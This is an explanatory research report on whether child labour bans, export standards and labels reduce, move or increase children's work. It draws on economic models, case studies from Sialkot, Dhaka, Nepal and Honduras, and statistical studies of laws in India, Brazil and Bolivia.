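In *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child-Labor Problem?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Economic Growth* in 2010), Doepke and Zilibotti argue that a ban on child labour in exports could make a ban on all child labour less likely. Supporters of an export ban might hope that it leads to a general ban, even if the export ban itself mostly moves children to other work.

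In Doepke and Zilibotti's account, employers who want cheap labour would oppose a general ban on child labour, and so would families who depend on their children's wages. The natural supporters are unskilled workers whose own children go to school, because they would face less competition for jobs and lose no family income. Doepke and Zilibotti note that labour unions in richer countries were often the main campaigners for child labour laws.

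The model has an export sector, represented by factories, and a domestic sector, represented by traditional farms. In factories, children and unskilled adults do the same light tasks, so they compete for jobs. Farms need both heavy work such as field labour, which only adults can do, and light work such as weeding and looking after small animals.

Foreign standards then exclude children from the factories. If enough adults are already doing light work on farms, they swap places with the children and nobody's wage changes, as happens with Baland and Duprez's label. If there are too few, unskilled adults' wages rise and children's wages fall. In that case, adults do all the light work in factories and the heavy work on farms, while children do the light farm work.

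Once foreign standards have moved children out of export industries, the children help the adults they used to compete with. A man who works in the fields, for example, benefits when a child does the weeding. If the government then banned child labour in every industry, some adults would have to take over the weeding, so unskilled wages would rise less than they would have without the foreign standards, and might even fall. Workers who might have campaigned for a general ban therefore have less to gain from one.

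Doepke and Zilibotti simulate an invented economy in which exporters gradually need more skilled workers. At the start, about 45 per cent of unskilled parents send their children to school. The share grows as skills become more valuable, and it passes half in the fifth period. A majority of unskilled workers then wants a ban, and child labour ends.

In another run, foreign countries impose standards on exports in the second period. Child labour falls at once and unskilled adults earn more. But in the fifth period, a general ban would lower unskilled wages in the short run, so these workers don't support it. The share of children working stays above 10 per cent for the rest of the simulation. In the long run, unskilled wages rise by only a little over half as much as in the run without foreign standards.

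This is a serious objection to export standards, but each period in the simulation represents a generation, so the economy without foreign standards bans child labour only in the fifth generation. Until then, it has more child labour than the economy with the standards. Someone who cared mainly about children in the next few decades could reasonably prefer the standards, even if the simulation were accurate.

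Doepke and Zilibotti write that standards might instead help if they led many more families to send their children to school. This could increase support for a ban, provided that the ban would still raise wages. They think this unlikely, because families that lose their children's wages may be less able to afford school. They also assume that unskilled workers have enough political power to get a law passed. Where unions are weak and business lobbies can block reform, foreign pressure might strengthen supporters of a ban, though Doepke and Zilibotti would still prefer that the pressure not single out exports.

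Bangladesh in the 1990s was closer to this last case. Without union rights, factory workers were in a poor position to campaign for anything. The country already had a law against employing children in factories but lacked enforcement, which foreign pressure eventually brought to the garment industry.

### When a ban reduces, moves or increases child labour

The conditions below can overlap. A ban in one city might cover a small industry, move some children to worse-paid work and help others through a stipend.

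| Conditions | Effect on children's work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A ban covers all work, the government enforces it, and adult wages rise enough to meet families' needs | Falls, and stays low even after repeal | Basu and Van |
| A ban covers all work, but adult wages stay too low | Falls only while enforcement lasts; families may become poorer | Basu and Van |
| A ban or label covers a small part of the economy, adults can replace the children, and other jobs pay them equally well | Moves, with little change in the total | Basu and Van; Baland and Duprez |
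| A ban covers a small part of the economy, other jobs pay children less, and families need a fixed amount | Moves and increases | Invented example |
| A boycott lowers children's wages, adult wages don't rise, and children can work longer | Increases | Basu and Zarghamee |
| A boycott makes child labour almost worthless | Falls, though families may become poorer | Basu and Zarghamee |
| A reliable stipend replaces most of the child's lost wage | Falls, even if other jobs pay less | Invented example |
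| Families can borrow cheaply and schools are good enough to justify it | More likely to fall | Jafarey and Lahiri |
| Export standards end competition between adults and children, and workers stop supporting a general ban | Moves or falls at first, but may last longer | Doepke and Zilibotti |

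## What happened when football and carpet makers shut children out?

In the 1990s, Sialkot district in north-eastern Pakistan made about three-quarters of the world's footballs. About 40,000 people worked in the trade, most of them in villages, according to the International Labor Rights Fund's *Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry* (1999). They sewed the panels together by hand at home, in village workshops or in stitching centres, and subcontractors paid them by the ball. When foreigners objected to child labour there, the manufacturers agreed on a timetable for ending it. A charity surveyed the families at the start, which nobody had done in Dhaka. That makes Sialkot a better place to look for displacement, the movement of work from places a rule covers to places it doesn't.

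### Scandal and agreement

Reebok, an American sportswear company that bought footballs from Pakistan, heard before the public did, in about 1994, that up to 20 per cent of the country's football stitchers might be children, according to the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights, Soccer Balls, and Better Business Practices* (1997). In 1995 a gunman killed Iqbal Masih, a boy who had escaped bonded work in a carpet workshop and become a campaigner. Naseem treats the killing as a turning point for Pakistan's carpet and football makers in *Globalization and its Impact on Child Labor in Soccer Ball Industry*.

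The following year *Life* magazine reported that Pakistani children were stitching footballs for six cents an hour (Common Dreams, 2010). The real figure may have been a little higher. The International Labor Rights Fund reported that children earned about 50 cents a ball and that an average worker finished two or three balls a day. That comes to 9 to 15 cents an hour over a 10- or 11-hour day, though young children probably worked more slowly than average and so earned less.

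An ILO-funded survey in 1996 estimated that 7,000 children aged 5 to 14 stitched footballs full-time, roughly one worker in six. Many more stitched them after school.

The International Labor Rights Fund, an American campaign group, was already running its "Foul Ball" campaign when FIFA, football's world governing body, adopted a labour code in September 1996 for balls that carried its label. The code banned child labour and guaranteed workers fair conditions and the right to organise and bargain. Sporting goods companies disliked it. On 14 February 1997, in Atlanta, the Sialkot Chamber of Commerce and Industry signed an agreement with the ILO and UNICEF that covered only child labour. According to the Fund, nobody put the FIFA code into effect.

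The Atlanta Agreement gave the football industry 18 months to stop using children under 14. *Dropping the Ball* (Ewing, 2008) describes how manufacturers who joined also promised to end stitching at home, and foreign brands promised to buy only from them. Monitors could make surprise visits to a few hundred stitching centres, but not to every house in 1,450 villages. The agreement therefore ended all home stitching, so adults who stitched at home also had to move to a centre or stop.

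### What the families stood to lose

Save the Children UK's *Stitching Footballs* (1997) reports a survey of 428 households around Sialkot. It appeared three months after the agreement, as a baseline for judging how the programme affected children and their families.

Four-fifths of the child stitchers said they worked to help pay for basic needs such as food and clothing. Only 20 per cent were at school, although 58 per cent had received some education. Of those not at school, 72 per cent said their families couldn't afford it, and 24 per cent preferred work because the schools taught them nothing useful. Children's stitching brought in 23 per cent of household income on average. To replace this, the rest of the family would have had to earn 30 per cent more, and many families had no unemployed adult to take over the stitching.

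Save the Children thought football stitching was safer than the other jobs open to children nearby. Long hours of stitching could damage finger joints and strain the eyes, but the work involved none of the heat, sharp tools or toxic substances of brick-making and surgical instrument manufacture, two important local industries. The charity warned that removing children from stitching too quickly might push them into such work. It asked for at least five years to phase out their work, but the agreement allowed 18 months.

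Save the Children and the International Labor Rights Fund disagreed about whether children were working in debt bondage. The Fund reported that local activists had found many children working in bondage to pay off their parents' loans. Save the Children found that contractors gave families small advances, which served as cheap credit and did not tie anyone to a particular manufacturer. This matters because a child who escapes bondage gains something that a child who only loses a job does not. Save the Children's household survey is probably the better guide to the typical family, though families in debt to a contractor might have been afraid to say so.

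The survey also found that women made up 58 per cent of adult stitchers in these communities. Many would not be able to work at a stitching centre because they had children and animals to look after, or because their families would not allow it. Save the Children could not work out how much these women earned, so its 23 per cent figure leaves out what a household would lose if the mother had to stop stitching as well. It recommended single-sex units in the villages, and higher pay per ball so that adults could replace the children's earnings.

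### Where the stitching went

The ILO reviewed the programme in November 1998, after its first year. Thirty-six manufacturers, about half of those in the district, had joined, and they made 65 to 70 per cent of its exports. Half of them had moved their production into monitored centres, while the others still sent some work to children at home. Fifteen monitors, working in pairs, covered 379 centres and had found 163 children. About 5,400 children attended the programme's education centres, though many still stitched part-time at home.

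Between August and October 1998, local activists working with the International Labor Rights Fund visited 23 randomly chosen village centres and found children in eight. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ILO, whose 163 children could have come from as many as 163 centres. But the activists found theirs in a single round of visits during the slow season, when, adults told them, fewer children were needed. The adults also said that the monitors were local people everyone recognised, so employers often had warning of a visit.

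The same villagers said that some stitching had moved from the centres into private homes, which the monitors could not enter. They also said that some manufacturers had moved to neighbouring districts, outside the monitors' area, and that some children had gone to work in the surgical instruments industry.

All this came from interviews, and the Fund was a critic of the programme. Later evidence makes the first claim fairly convincing. According to sustainability.sport's *From stitching to playing*, an account of the ILO's work, monitors found no children at the stitching centres after March 1999. But in interviews Siegmann conducted in Sialkot in 2007 for *Soccer Ball Production for Nike in Pakistan* (2008), observers confirmed that children had been stitching for Saga Sports, a large manufacturer that took part in the programme. Both accounts can be true, because the monitors were checking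 the centres and most of these children had worked in home-based workshops.

The amount of work that moved into homes is harder to judge. Observers told Siegmann that home-based workers were about 5 per cent of the people producing for Saga. That would be some 400 people, including adults, so Saga's home workshops can have absorbed only a small part of the original 7,000 children. Other firms may have used homes more heavily. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, later reported that a slump in hand-stitched footballs had left almost 50,000 workers out of work or at risk of losing their jobs, and that about 16,000 of them worked at home. Home stitching had evidently continued on a large scale after the agreement.

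The move into surgical instruments is the most quoted example of displacement from Sialkot. Nearly ten years after the agreement, Doug Cahn wrote in *A crucial goal remains to be scored* that in many cases child labourers had moved to the instrument makers. Mughal reported in a newspaper article, *Hazardous work* (2013), that the football monitors had found one child stitching that year, while a 2004 ILO study had counted 5,133 children making surgical goods. In that study's sample of 400 working children, about 72 per cent had suffered an illness or injury from their work.

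These figures are consistent with displacement but don't prove it. Save the Children described making surgical instruments as work open to children in 1997, before the agreement had taken effect, so many of the 5,133 might have been there anyway. The villagers said in 1998 that children often went into surgical work when football orders were slack, which could have happened in any year. A child who was seven in 1997 turned 14 in 2004, so if the ILO study used the same age limit as the football agreement, hardly any of the children it counted could have been full-time stitchers seven years earlier. At most, they were younger children who might have become stitchers if the trade had still been open to them.

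Muneeb, a 14-year-old boy in Mughal's report, polished scissors on a grinding wheel. He had started work because his mother died of tuberculosis that April and his father had disappeared. His sister stitched footballs, as their mother had done, so a visitor might easily have guessed, wrongly, that the agreement had pushed him out of the family trade.

The two industries exported from the same district but had very different records on child labour, and the more dangerous one was under less pressure. The clearest difference between them was what their buyers demanded. The president of the Sialkot chamber told Mughal that instrument makers didn't pay for monitoring because their buyers did not ask for it. A factory owner who exported instruments to the United States said that there were no children in his factory and that he could not control what happened in his contractors' shops.

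The U.S. Department of Labor's *Elimination of Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry in Sialkot, Pakistan* credits the programme with withdrawing 9,532 children from football stitching between 1997 and 2004 and preventing another 1,440 from starting. The number withdrawn exceeds the original estimate of 7,000 child stitchers, probably because new children kept taking up the work and the estimate left out part-timers. These figures don't show whether the children's families recovered the lost income.

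At Saga, at least, adult pay did not keep up with prices. The company paid 40 rupees (66 cents) a ball in its centres and had not changed that rate for six years, while prices had risen by about 40 per cent. The pay for each ball therefore bought nearly 30 per cent less than it had six years earlier. Most women made three balls a day because they also had housework to do, and they earned less than 3,000 rupees a month, below the legal minimum wage of 4,000.

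Khan, Munir and Willmott (2007), in *A Dark Side of Institutional Entrepreneurship*, accept that the Sialkot cluster eliminated child labour, but argue that the way the reformers solved and reported the problem deflected attention from its darker side. *'I feel like a foreign agent'*, a 2010 article on the charities involved, similarly blames the project's unintended harm on Western assumptions that ignored local circumstances. The fate of the FIFA code supports the first argument. With a right to bargain, Sialkot's stitchers might have raised their pay per ball, which Save the Children thought would reduce the need for children's work.

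### Nike leaves its supplier

In November 2006 Nike announced that it would stop buying from Saga, its only football supplier in Pakistan. Nike's main accusations were child labour and unauthorised subcontracting to homes, according to Siegmann. Ewing, a consultant who took part in a review of the project a few months later, says Nike also accused Saga of harassing, underpaying and wrongfully dismissing workers. An audit by the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring body, confirmed the child labour allegation. Some people in Sialkot suspected that Nike's real motive was to get cheaper balls. Nike moved orders to China and Thailand for a time, partly for machine-stitched balls.

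Most of Saga's roughly 8,000 workers lost their jobs. Only a small fraction of them had worked at home, where most of the children worked.

Nike returned in 2007 with a new supplier, Silver Star, and much better terms for workers. Every worker was to be a registered full-time employee with benefits and an hourly wage, earning at least the new legal minimum of 4,600 rupees a month. Some stitchers preferred piecework because it left them time to farm, but the larger problem was that Silver Star offered so few jobs. Its managers told Siegmann that they had hired about two-thirds of Saga's former workers, which would be over 5,000 people, but the factory employed only 850. Outside observers put the share at 10 per cent, which is close to the maximum possible for a workforce of that size.

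Women lost the most. Very few had worked in Saga's main factory, but they made up about 16 per cent of the workforce in its stitching centres and half of the stitchers in the small sub-centres. Silver Star made all its balls in one factory on the edge of Sialkot city, too far for most village women to travel. About 80 per cent of the jobs Saga had provided for women disappeared.

Nike left Saga partly to get its balls out of home workshops, but its departure led at least one Saga stitcher to move into one. Siegmann met this woman, whom she calls Sadia. She had worked in a Saga sub-centre and now stitched for another exporter in a home-based workshop with about a dozen others. She earned 38 rupees a ball, slightly more than a Saga sub-centre had paid.

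Only about a third of Saga's workforce had permanent contracts. Most of these workers received severance pay, though some of the cheques bounced. The informal workers got nothing. Nike arranged for the Pakistan Institute of Labour Education and Research to study the dismissed workers and give them legal aid and training, but when Siegmann wrote, there was no information on how many had found other jobs.

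### Rugmark and the carpet weavers

Carpet makers in India and Nepal responded to foreign pressure with a label, Rugmark (later renamed GoodWeave), which certified carpets made without child labour. Its inspectors visited the looms and offered any children they found working there places in Rugmark schools. Importers paid for the schools through a fee for using the label.

The Indian campaigner Kailash Satyarthi supplied much of the idea for the label, but according to Foreign Policy In Focus, which supported the scheme, it made no progress until some carpet exporters began to worry about losing the American market. Senator Harkin's bill had given them reason to worry. They then joined Satyarthi's coalition, UNICEF and other organisations in launching the label. The same threat that led garment owners in Dhaka to dismiss children helped to create a programme that included schools. Congress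 eventually passed a narrower ban, in October 1997, on imports made by forced or indentured children.

Producing countries keep less than 10 per cent of their hand-knotted carpets, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, which leaves little room for the swap between export and local production that Baland and Duprez described. But children turned away from a labelled workshop could still weave for foreign buyers who didn't care about the label or were fooled by an imitation. CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre that studies India, points out that most hand-knotted carpets sold in Europe and North America carry some reassuring label, and that many of these labels mean nothing. In *The impact of social labelling on child labour in India's carpet industry*, Sharma, Sharma and Raj (2000) examined four competing schemes in India alone.

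The best evidence on what the labels achieved comes from household surveys. *The trade-off between child labor and schooling* (Chakrabarty, Grote and Lüchters, 2006) uses interviews with 410 households in Nepal's Kathmandu Valley. Children were less likely to work where the carpet industry had a labelling programme, and the organisations behind the labels made former child workers more likely to go to school. Children were also less likely to work if the adults earned more, which fits Basu and Van's luxury axiom, and more likely if the household had more children.

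For *Impact of social labeling on child labor in the Indian carpet industry*, Chakrabarty and Grote interviewed 417 households in northern India and divided them by how many calories they ate. Their *Child Labor in Carpet Weaving* (2009), which covers India and Nepal, found that labelling was associated with the removal of children from work in households above the subsistence level, but found no significant effect in households below it.

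This is to be expected if the poorest families can't give up a child's wage, whether or not the carpet has a label. It also means that the label did the least for the children in greatest need. Edmonds and Shrestha (2013), in *You Get What You Pay For*, later tested direct payments for schooling in Nepal, which reduced children's weaving only while the payments lasted.

These surveys compare households rather than following children who lost their weaving jobs. Manufacturers who adopted the label may already have employed few children or had better-off workers, in which case some of the difference would have existed without the label. The surveys may also have found no significant effect among the poorest families because the samples were too small to detect one.

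Counting only the child at the loom could also miss a brother or sister who goes out to work in her place. *Household Composition and the Response of Child Labor Supply* (Edmonds 2013) examines whether the effect of a higher export price on a child's work in Vietnam depends on who else is in the household. The study looks at the whole family, though it does not cover bans or carpets.

### The claim about Nepali girls

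Opponents of boycotts often say that thousands of Nepali girls went from carpet factories into prostitution when foreign buyers turned against child labour. This would count as an effect of the buyers' pressure only if thousands of girls did make that move, and did so because the factories had stopped employing them.

A survey might show that some women in brothels had once woven carpets. It would not show that they were there because the boycott had put them out of work, since a recruiter could have taken a girl from a factory that still employed children. Nepal's carpet industry was also in recession from 1995 to 2002, which could have cost weavers of any age their jobs. If foreign disapproval helped cause that recession, the boycott would be partly to blame, but so would anything else that reduced orders.

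A figure in the thousands can't show what the boycott did without a record of when and why each girl left the factory.

### Dismissals in Honduras

Garment factories in Honduras dismissed about 2,000 under-age workers in the mid-1990s, according to union representatives interviewed by the U.S. Department of Labor. The owners acted after a well-publicised case involving one under-age worker. When the officials visited, nobody reported any children in the export factories, and the Department did not record where the dismissed workers had gone. Apparel Search reproduces the Department's account under the title *Child Labor Report 2005*, but the interviews must date from about 1996, because Guatemalan workers told the officials about dismissals in January of that year.

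The same round of interviews showed that several plant managers in El Salvador refused to hire anyone under 18, although young people could legally work there from the age of 14. The managers believed that American retailers wanted this. Fear of bad publicity thus shut out teenagers who were legally old enough to work, though some got in with false papers. In Guatemala, a union leader described a district near the capital where women and children sewed for the export factories in almost every home.

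### Who was displaced, traced and paid

| Industry | Who lost work | What anyone learned about them afterwards | Who received help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballs, Sialkot, from 1997 | Child stitchers, and women who could not leave home to work | The ILO project set up a system to track children and families; other evidence comes mainly from interviews | About 5,400 children had places in education centres by late 1998; some families got access to credit and savings schemes |
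| Footballs, Saga Sports, 2006–07 | Most of 8,000 workers, including most of the women | No employment figures when Siegmann wrote | Most permanent staff received severance pay; informal workers received none |
| Carpets, India and Nepal | Children in labelled workshops | Chakrabarty and Grote compared households, but did not follow the children | Children whom Rugmark found, through its schools |
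| Garments, Honduras, about 1994 | About 2,000 under-age workers, according to unions | The Department of Labor recorded nothing | The Department of Labor recorded nothing |

Help usually went to people whom an employer or programme had on record, so home workers were the most likely to get none. Sometimes it depended on personal judgement. A football manufacturer in Sialkot and its Danish buyer ran a small education centre, which Muneeb attended for an hour a day between shifts at the grinding wheel. The centre had once paid the family of a much younger boy, Waqas, the 500 rupees a month he was earning in the surgical instrument industry, so that he could study full-time. It paid Muneeb's family's electricity bill, but did not replace his wage. When Mughal asked why, the woman who ran the centre said that Waqas had parents, whereas Muneeb and his brother had to learn to stand on their own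 feet.

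## What do statistical studies find when bans or trade rules change?

Hardly anyone has tracked children after a ban. Economists have instead used large household surveys to compare children affected by a new rule with similar children who weren't. Unlike the stories from Dhaka and Sialkot, their results come with a margin of error. But most of these studies concern a country's own labour laws, which can work quite differently from a foreign ban that affects only exporters.

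### India's ban of 1986

India's Child Labor (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from working in certain occupations and industries, including mining, foundries, weaving, construction, and the making of garments, matches, and hand-rolled cigarettes. Farm work was largely exempt, and family businesses could still employ their own children. Employers who broke the law risked a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, three months to a year in prison, or both.

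Employers took little risk in hiring children. A false age certificate cost 100 rupees, and some factories got round the Act by giving adults work to take home for their children. Between 2002 and 2008 inspectors made over 3 million visits and found about 163,000 violations, but the courts convicted only about 8,700 employers. The Act probably raised the cost of hiring children without preventing it.

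Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, concluded that the Act increased child labour. Their data come from India's National Sample Survey, which recorded each child's main activity over the previous year. They used one round from before the ban (1983) and two from after it (1987–88 and 1993–94), covering more than 357,000 children aged 6 to 13.

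The claim that the Act "increased" child labour means that child labour would have fallen further without it. Among 10- to 13-year-olds in India, the share whose main activity was work fell from 11.6 per cent in 1983 to 6.7 per cent in the two later rounds.

The simpler of their two comparisons is between children aged 10 to 13, whom the Act covered, and those aged 14 to 17, whom it didn't. If work fell less in the younger group, they attribute the difference to the Act. But older children may have had other reasons to leave work in these years, and more of them were working to begin with, so their rate could fall by more. With only one survey from before the ban, it is hard to check whether work rates in the two groups were already changing differently.

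Bharadwaj and his co-authors therefore relied more on a comparison of children of the same age whose siblings differed in age. For example, one 12-year-old girl might have a brother of 11 and another a brother of 15. The Act applies to both girls, so its direct effect on them should cancel out in the comparison. But it lowers what the 11-year-old brother can earn and doesn't affect the 15-year-old's wage. If the first family needed the boy's wages, his sister is now more likely to have to work.

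The table shows the main results in the 2015 draft by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The intervals, calculated from the draft's standard errors, show roughly how far chance could have moved each estimate. If an interval includes zero, there may have been no effect.

| Children compared | Outcome | Change after the ban | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 10–13, against those aged 14–17 | Any work | +2.6 points | 1.6 to 3.6 |
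| | Work in listed jobs | +0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| | Other work | +2.3 points | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Aged 10–13 with a sibling of 10–13, against those without | Any work | +0.9 points | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| | At school | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |
| Aged 6–9 with a sibling of 10–13, against those without | Any work | +0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| | At school | −3.1 points | −4.1 to −2.1 |
| Workers under 14, against those aged 14–21 | Wages | −7.8 per cent | −12 to −3 |

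Most of the extra work was in jobs the Act did not list. In the sibling comparison, the extra work was mainly unpaid work for the family, and work in listed jobs hardly changed. This resembles displacement, except that the total amount of work also rose.

The fall in wages links the ban to the extra work, but it is one of the weaker results. Only about 4 per cent of the 10- to 17-year-olds in the survey reported a wage, so the wage comparison had to include workers up to age 21. Among 10- to 17-year-olds alone, the estimated fall was 4.3 per cent, which could be due to chance. In a 2018 summary for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, Bharadwaj and colleagues placed the fall in manufacturing, the sector the Act targeted, but they were drawing on a 2013 draft. In their 2015 draft, they declined to estimate wages by sector because the mix of children reporting a wage in each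 sector had shifted after the ban.

### Is the Indian result too large?

Before the Act, only 0.9 per cent of children aged 10 to 13 worked in the jobs it listed. The simpler comparison implies that the Act raised child employment by 2.6 percentage points, nearly three times that share. It would be surprising if a poorly enforced ban drew far more children into work than had held the banned jobs.

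Bharadwaj and his co-authors respond that the Act also imposed rest breaks and banned night work and overtime in many jobs where children could still legally work, so it may have raised the cost of hiring them there too. They add that the survey recorded only a child's main activity, so a girl who went from working three days a week to five could count as a new worker.

The sibling estimate is smaller, but it also implies a strong response. In 1983, about 12 in 100 children with a sibling aged 10 to 13 had a brother or sister under 14 at work, compared with about 1 in 100 in the other group. If the whole 0.9-point rise came from families with a child under 14 at work, roughly 9 in every 100 of their children went to work because a sibling's wage had fallen by 8 per cent. That is possible for families with nothing to spare, but it is a large response to a wage cut of that size.

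The schooling result for the youngest children, aged 6 to 9, is also odd. Attendance fell by 3.1 points, but work and housework together rose by only 0.7, so most of the children who apparently missed school because of the ban were not recorded as mainly doing either. Perhaps their families could no longer pay for school, or something else was keeping them at home.

Other checks support the result. Having a brother or sister aged 1 to 4, 5 to 9 or 14 to 17 made no significant difference, as one would expect if the ban worked through the wages of 10- to 13-year-olds. A test that used a false start date for the ban, between the two later surveys, also showed no effect. The sibling effect was about 1.5 points larger in states where more households depended on the listed industries, and about 1.4 points larger where inspectors visited more often. Both differences could be due to chance, and the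 inspection figures date from 1997 to 2005, years after the children answered the survey.

The estimated effect on families' living standards shrank from one version of the study to the next. In the 2013 draft, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote that households were worse off in spending, calorie intake and assets. In 2015 they found small losses in assets and diet quality, and no change in total spending or calories. The 2020 abstract reports no economically meaningful change in household outcomes, so only the drafts support the claim that the ban left families measurably poorer. The lack of change need not contradict the rest of the study, since families may have kept eating as before by sending another child to work.

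The survey also lacked usable information on hours worked, so it cannot show whether children already working full-time had to work longer for lower pay, as the girl in the earlier invented example did.

### Minimum ages in 59 countries

If employers obeyed a minimum age of 14, many more 14-year-olds than 13-year-olds would be in paid work. In *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor*, Edmonds and Shrestha (2012) looked for this pattern in surveys from 59 mostly low-income countries. A child's age explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in paid work. According to the working-paper version, characteristics shared by all the children in a household explained 63 per cent.

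Edmonds and Shrestha found no sign that any of the countries enforced its minimum working age, although one appeared to enforce its rules on light work. In their data, a child's family was a far better predictor of paid work than whether the law allowed it.

These results don't show what an enforced ban would do, because the researchers found hardly any enforcement to study. Their test also works only if the law affects children on one side of the age limit and not the other. An employer who can't tell a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old may turn both away, or pay both less.

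In the Indian study, even a weakly enforced law seemed to matter. But when Bharadwaj and his co-authors compared only 13- and 14-year-olds, they too found no clear effect. The two studies may therefore be consistent, because a law could change what families do without producing a jump in employment at the legal age.

The IZA World of Labor policy summary *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* concludes from the 59 countries that minimum-age laws should not be the focus of efforts against child labour. It also recommends matching the minimum working age to the age at which compulsory schooling ends.

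### Brazil raises the minimum age to 16

On 16 December 1998 a constitutional amendment in Brazil raised the minimum working age from 14 to 16. Children who already had jobs could keep them, and in practice the amendment mostly affected those who turned 14 after that date. A boy born on 10 December 1984 could look for a job, while one born ten days later was supposed to wait two years. Parents could not have planned births around a law 14 years away, so children born just before and just after the cut-off should otherwise have been much alike.

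Economists who used this cut-off, or the same change in the law, reached different conclusions. Bargain and Boutin, in *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (2021), could not rule out that the ban had no overall effect, but found suggestive evidence that child labour fell in regions with more labour inspections. Piza and Souza, in *The Causal Impacts of Child Labor Law in Brazil* (2016), found that the ban cut boys' labour force participation by 4 percentage points, mostly by reducing informal work, and had no effect on girls.

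Piza, Souza and colleagues (2022), in *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, explain most of the disagreement. Bargain and Boutin counted unpaid as well as paid work, and included girls and rural areas. A ban was unlikely to affect many of these children. Nearly all unpaid 14-year-olds worked for their own households, and four-fifths of working 14-year-olds in rural areas were unpaid. More than half of the urban girls in paid jobs were housekeepers, generally in an employer's home where no inspector would see them. Bargain and Boutin also removed 16 per cent of the sample by leaving out children who were not the household head's son or daughter, and some households because of the head's age.

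Piza and colleagues agree that the ban had no measurable effect on Brazilian children as a whole. They did find an effect on boys in towns and cities, who made up half of all children in paid work. The table compares boys who turned 14 in the ten weeks after the cut-off with those who did so in the ten weeks before it. A negative number means the boys affected by the ban did less of the activity.

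| Urban boys | Gap in 1998, before the law | Gap in 1999, after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Working or looking for work | −4.0 points (−8.5 to 0.4) | −6.7 points (−11.0 to −1.5) |
| Paid work | −1.8 points (−4.8 to 1.4) | −5.2 points (−9.3 to −1.1) |
| Unpaid work | 0.0 points (−2.9 to 2.9) | −0.3 points (−3.7 to 2.9) |
| School and no work | 1.7 points (−2.9 to 6.3) | 8.0 points (2.6 to 13) |

About 15 per cent of the unaffected boys had paid jobs, so the 5.2-point gap is a fall of 35 per cent. That is a large effect in a country where few children worked legally. The World Bank noted on its blog that 9 per cent of 14-year-olds were working in 1999 and only 1.3 per cent held a registered job. But the penalty for hiring a child was heavier than for hiring an adult off the books. About two-thirds of working urban boys had paid jobs in factories or offices, where an inspector might visit, so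 some employers probably decided not to risk employing a boy.

In 1998, before the law existed, the later-born boys were already doing somewhat less paid work, which is a reason to think the law's real effect was smaller. This earlier gap may be due to chance or to age, since the boys in the unaffected group were about ten weeks older on average and boys were entering work rapidly at 13 and 14. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves a fall of about 3.4 points, close to Piza and Souza's 4.

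Piza and colleagues also focused on urban boys after finding no effect for all children together. They had good reasons to expect an effect in that group, but testing enough groups will eventually produce a significant result by chance. With a more conventional method and the 1999 survey alone, they estimated falls of 2 to 4 points, and only the estimate from the widest range of birth dates was weakly significant. Adding the 2001 survey gave clearer falls of 3.4 to 4.2 points.

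### Did the Brazilian boys move to other work?

The Brazilian studies allow a test of displacement that the evidence from Dhaka did not. If urban boys had moved from paid jobs to helping in a family business, unpaid work should have risen, but the best estimate shows no rise. The margin of error still allows for a rise of up to 2.9 points, more than half of the fall in paid work, so some boys may have moved without the survey detecting it. An earlier version of *Minimum age regulation and child labor* also looked for a shift into less visible work and for other family members working in the children's place, and found neither.

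Many of the boys who didn't work went to school, where most of them were already enrolled. In 1998, 90 per cent of Brazilian 14-year-olds were enrolled, and four-fifths of those who worked also attended school. A Brazilian boy who lost his job, or never got one, could therefore stay in school. Nearly all the garment workers in Khair's survey were out of school, so a girl dismissed in Dhaka would first have had to find a school that would take her.

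On average, Brazilian families also depended less on the money. In households with a 14-year-old, the wages of everyone aged 17 or under averaged about 5 per cent of income. That average includes many households where no child worked, and in a tenth of all these households children earned more than 20 per cent. The fall in paid work was concentrated among boys whose mothers had not reached high school, so poorer families did lose earnings. Cash grants to poor families can't explain the change, since Brazil's programme was still at the pilot stage.

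The gain in school time had little measurable lasting effect. At 18, the affected boys were still nearly 20 per cent less likely to have a paid job, perhaps because they had less work experience. Between 22 and 29, they did no better or worse than the others in education, employment or wages. However, few urban boys were affected at 14, so a later survey could easily miss a modest effect on their adult lives.

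### Bolivia legalises work from the age of 10

Bolivia changed its law in the opposite direction in 2014, lowering the minimum working age from 14 to 10 and giving young workers legal protections. In *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers*, Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio found that work by under-14s fell. The fall was larger where inspections were more likely and seemed to come mainly from the most visible kinds of work. They doubt that the cost of complying with the protections explains the fall. Employers probably thought a young child on the premises would now attract an inspector.

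In a summary on VoxDev, a development economics website, the researchers argue that extra scrutiny can change informal labour markets even when enforcement is far from perfect. The threat to BGMEA's members was also mostly scrutiny. But visible work would fall whether children stopped working or moved into hidden work, so the conclusion depends heavily on how well a household survey captures hidden work. Parents may also say less about a young child's job when child labour is in the news.

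The threat of inspection seems to have reduced children's work in Brazil and Bolivia, but in India the rise in children's work was, if anything, larger where inspectors were more active. Poverty may be one reason for the difference, since the effects of India's ban were concentrated in the poorest families. Piza and colleagues report that after Mexico raised its minimum working age in 2015, children were less likely to work and more likely to be enrolled at school. They also note that the American laws of the early twentieth century had only small effects on employment, and that child labour fell further where states combined them with compulsory schooling.

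### From domestic laws to foreign bans

The Indian and Brazilian results are an imperfect guide to the Harkin Bill because they concern domestic laws. Employers who break a domestic law risk a fine no matter who buys their goods, while a foreign ban or boycott puts exporters at risk of losing their customers.

One difference between the Indian and Bangladeshi cases is coverage. About 12 per cent of Indian households lived mainly from industries on the government's list, ranging from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent across the states. In states below the middle of that range, the sibling effect was only 0.2 points and could easily have been zero. Bangladesh's garment factories employed so few of the country's working children that a national survey like India's would probably have found no change in child labour after the dismissals, even if every dismissed child had gone straight to another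 job.

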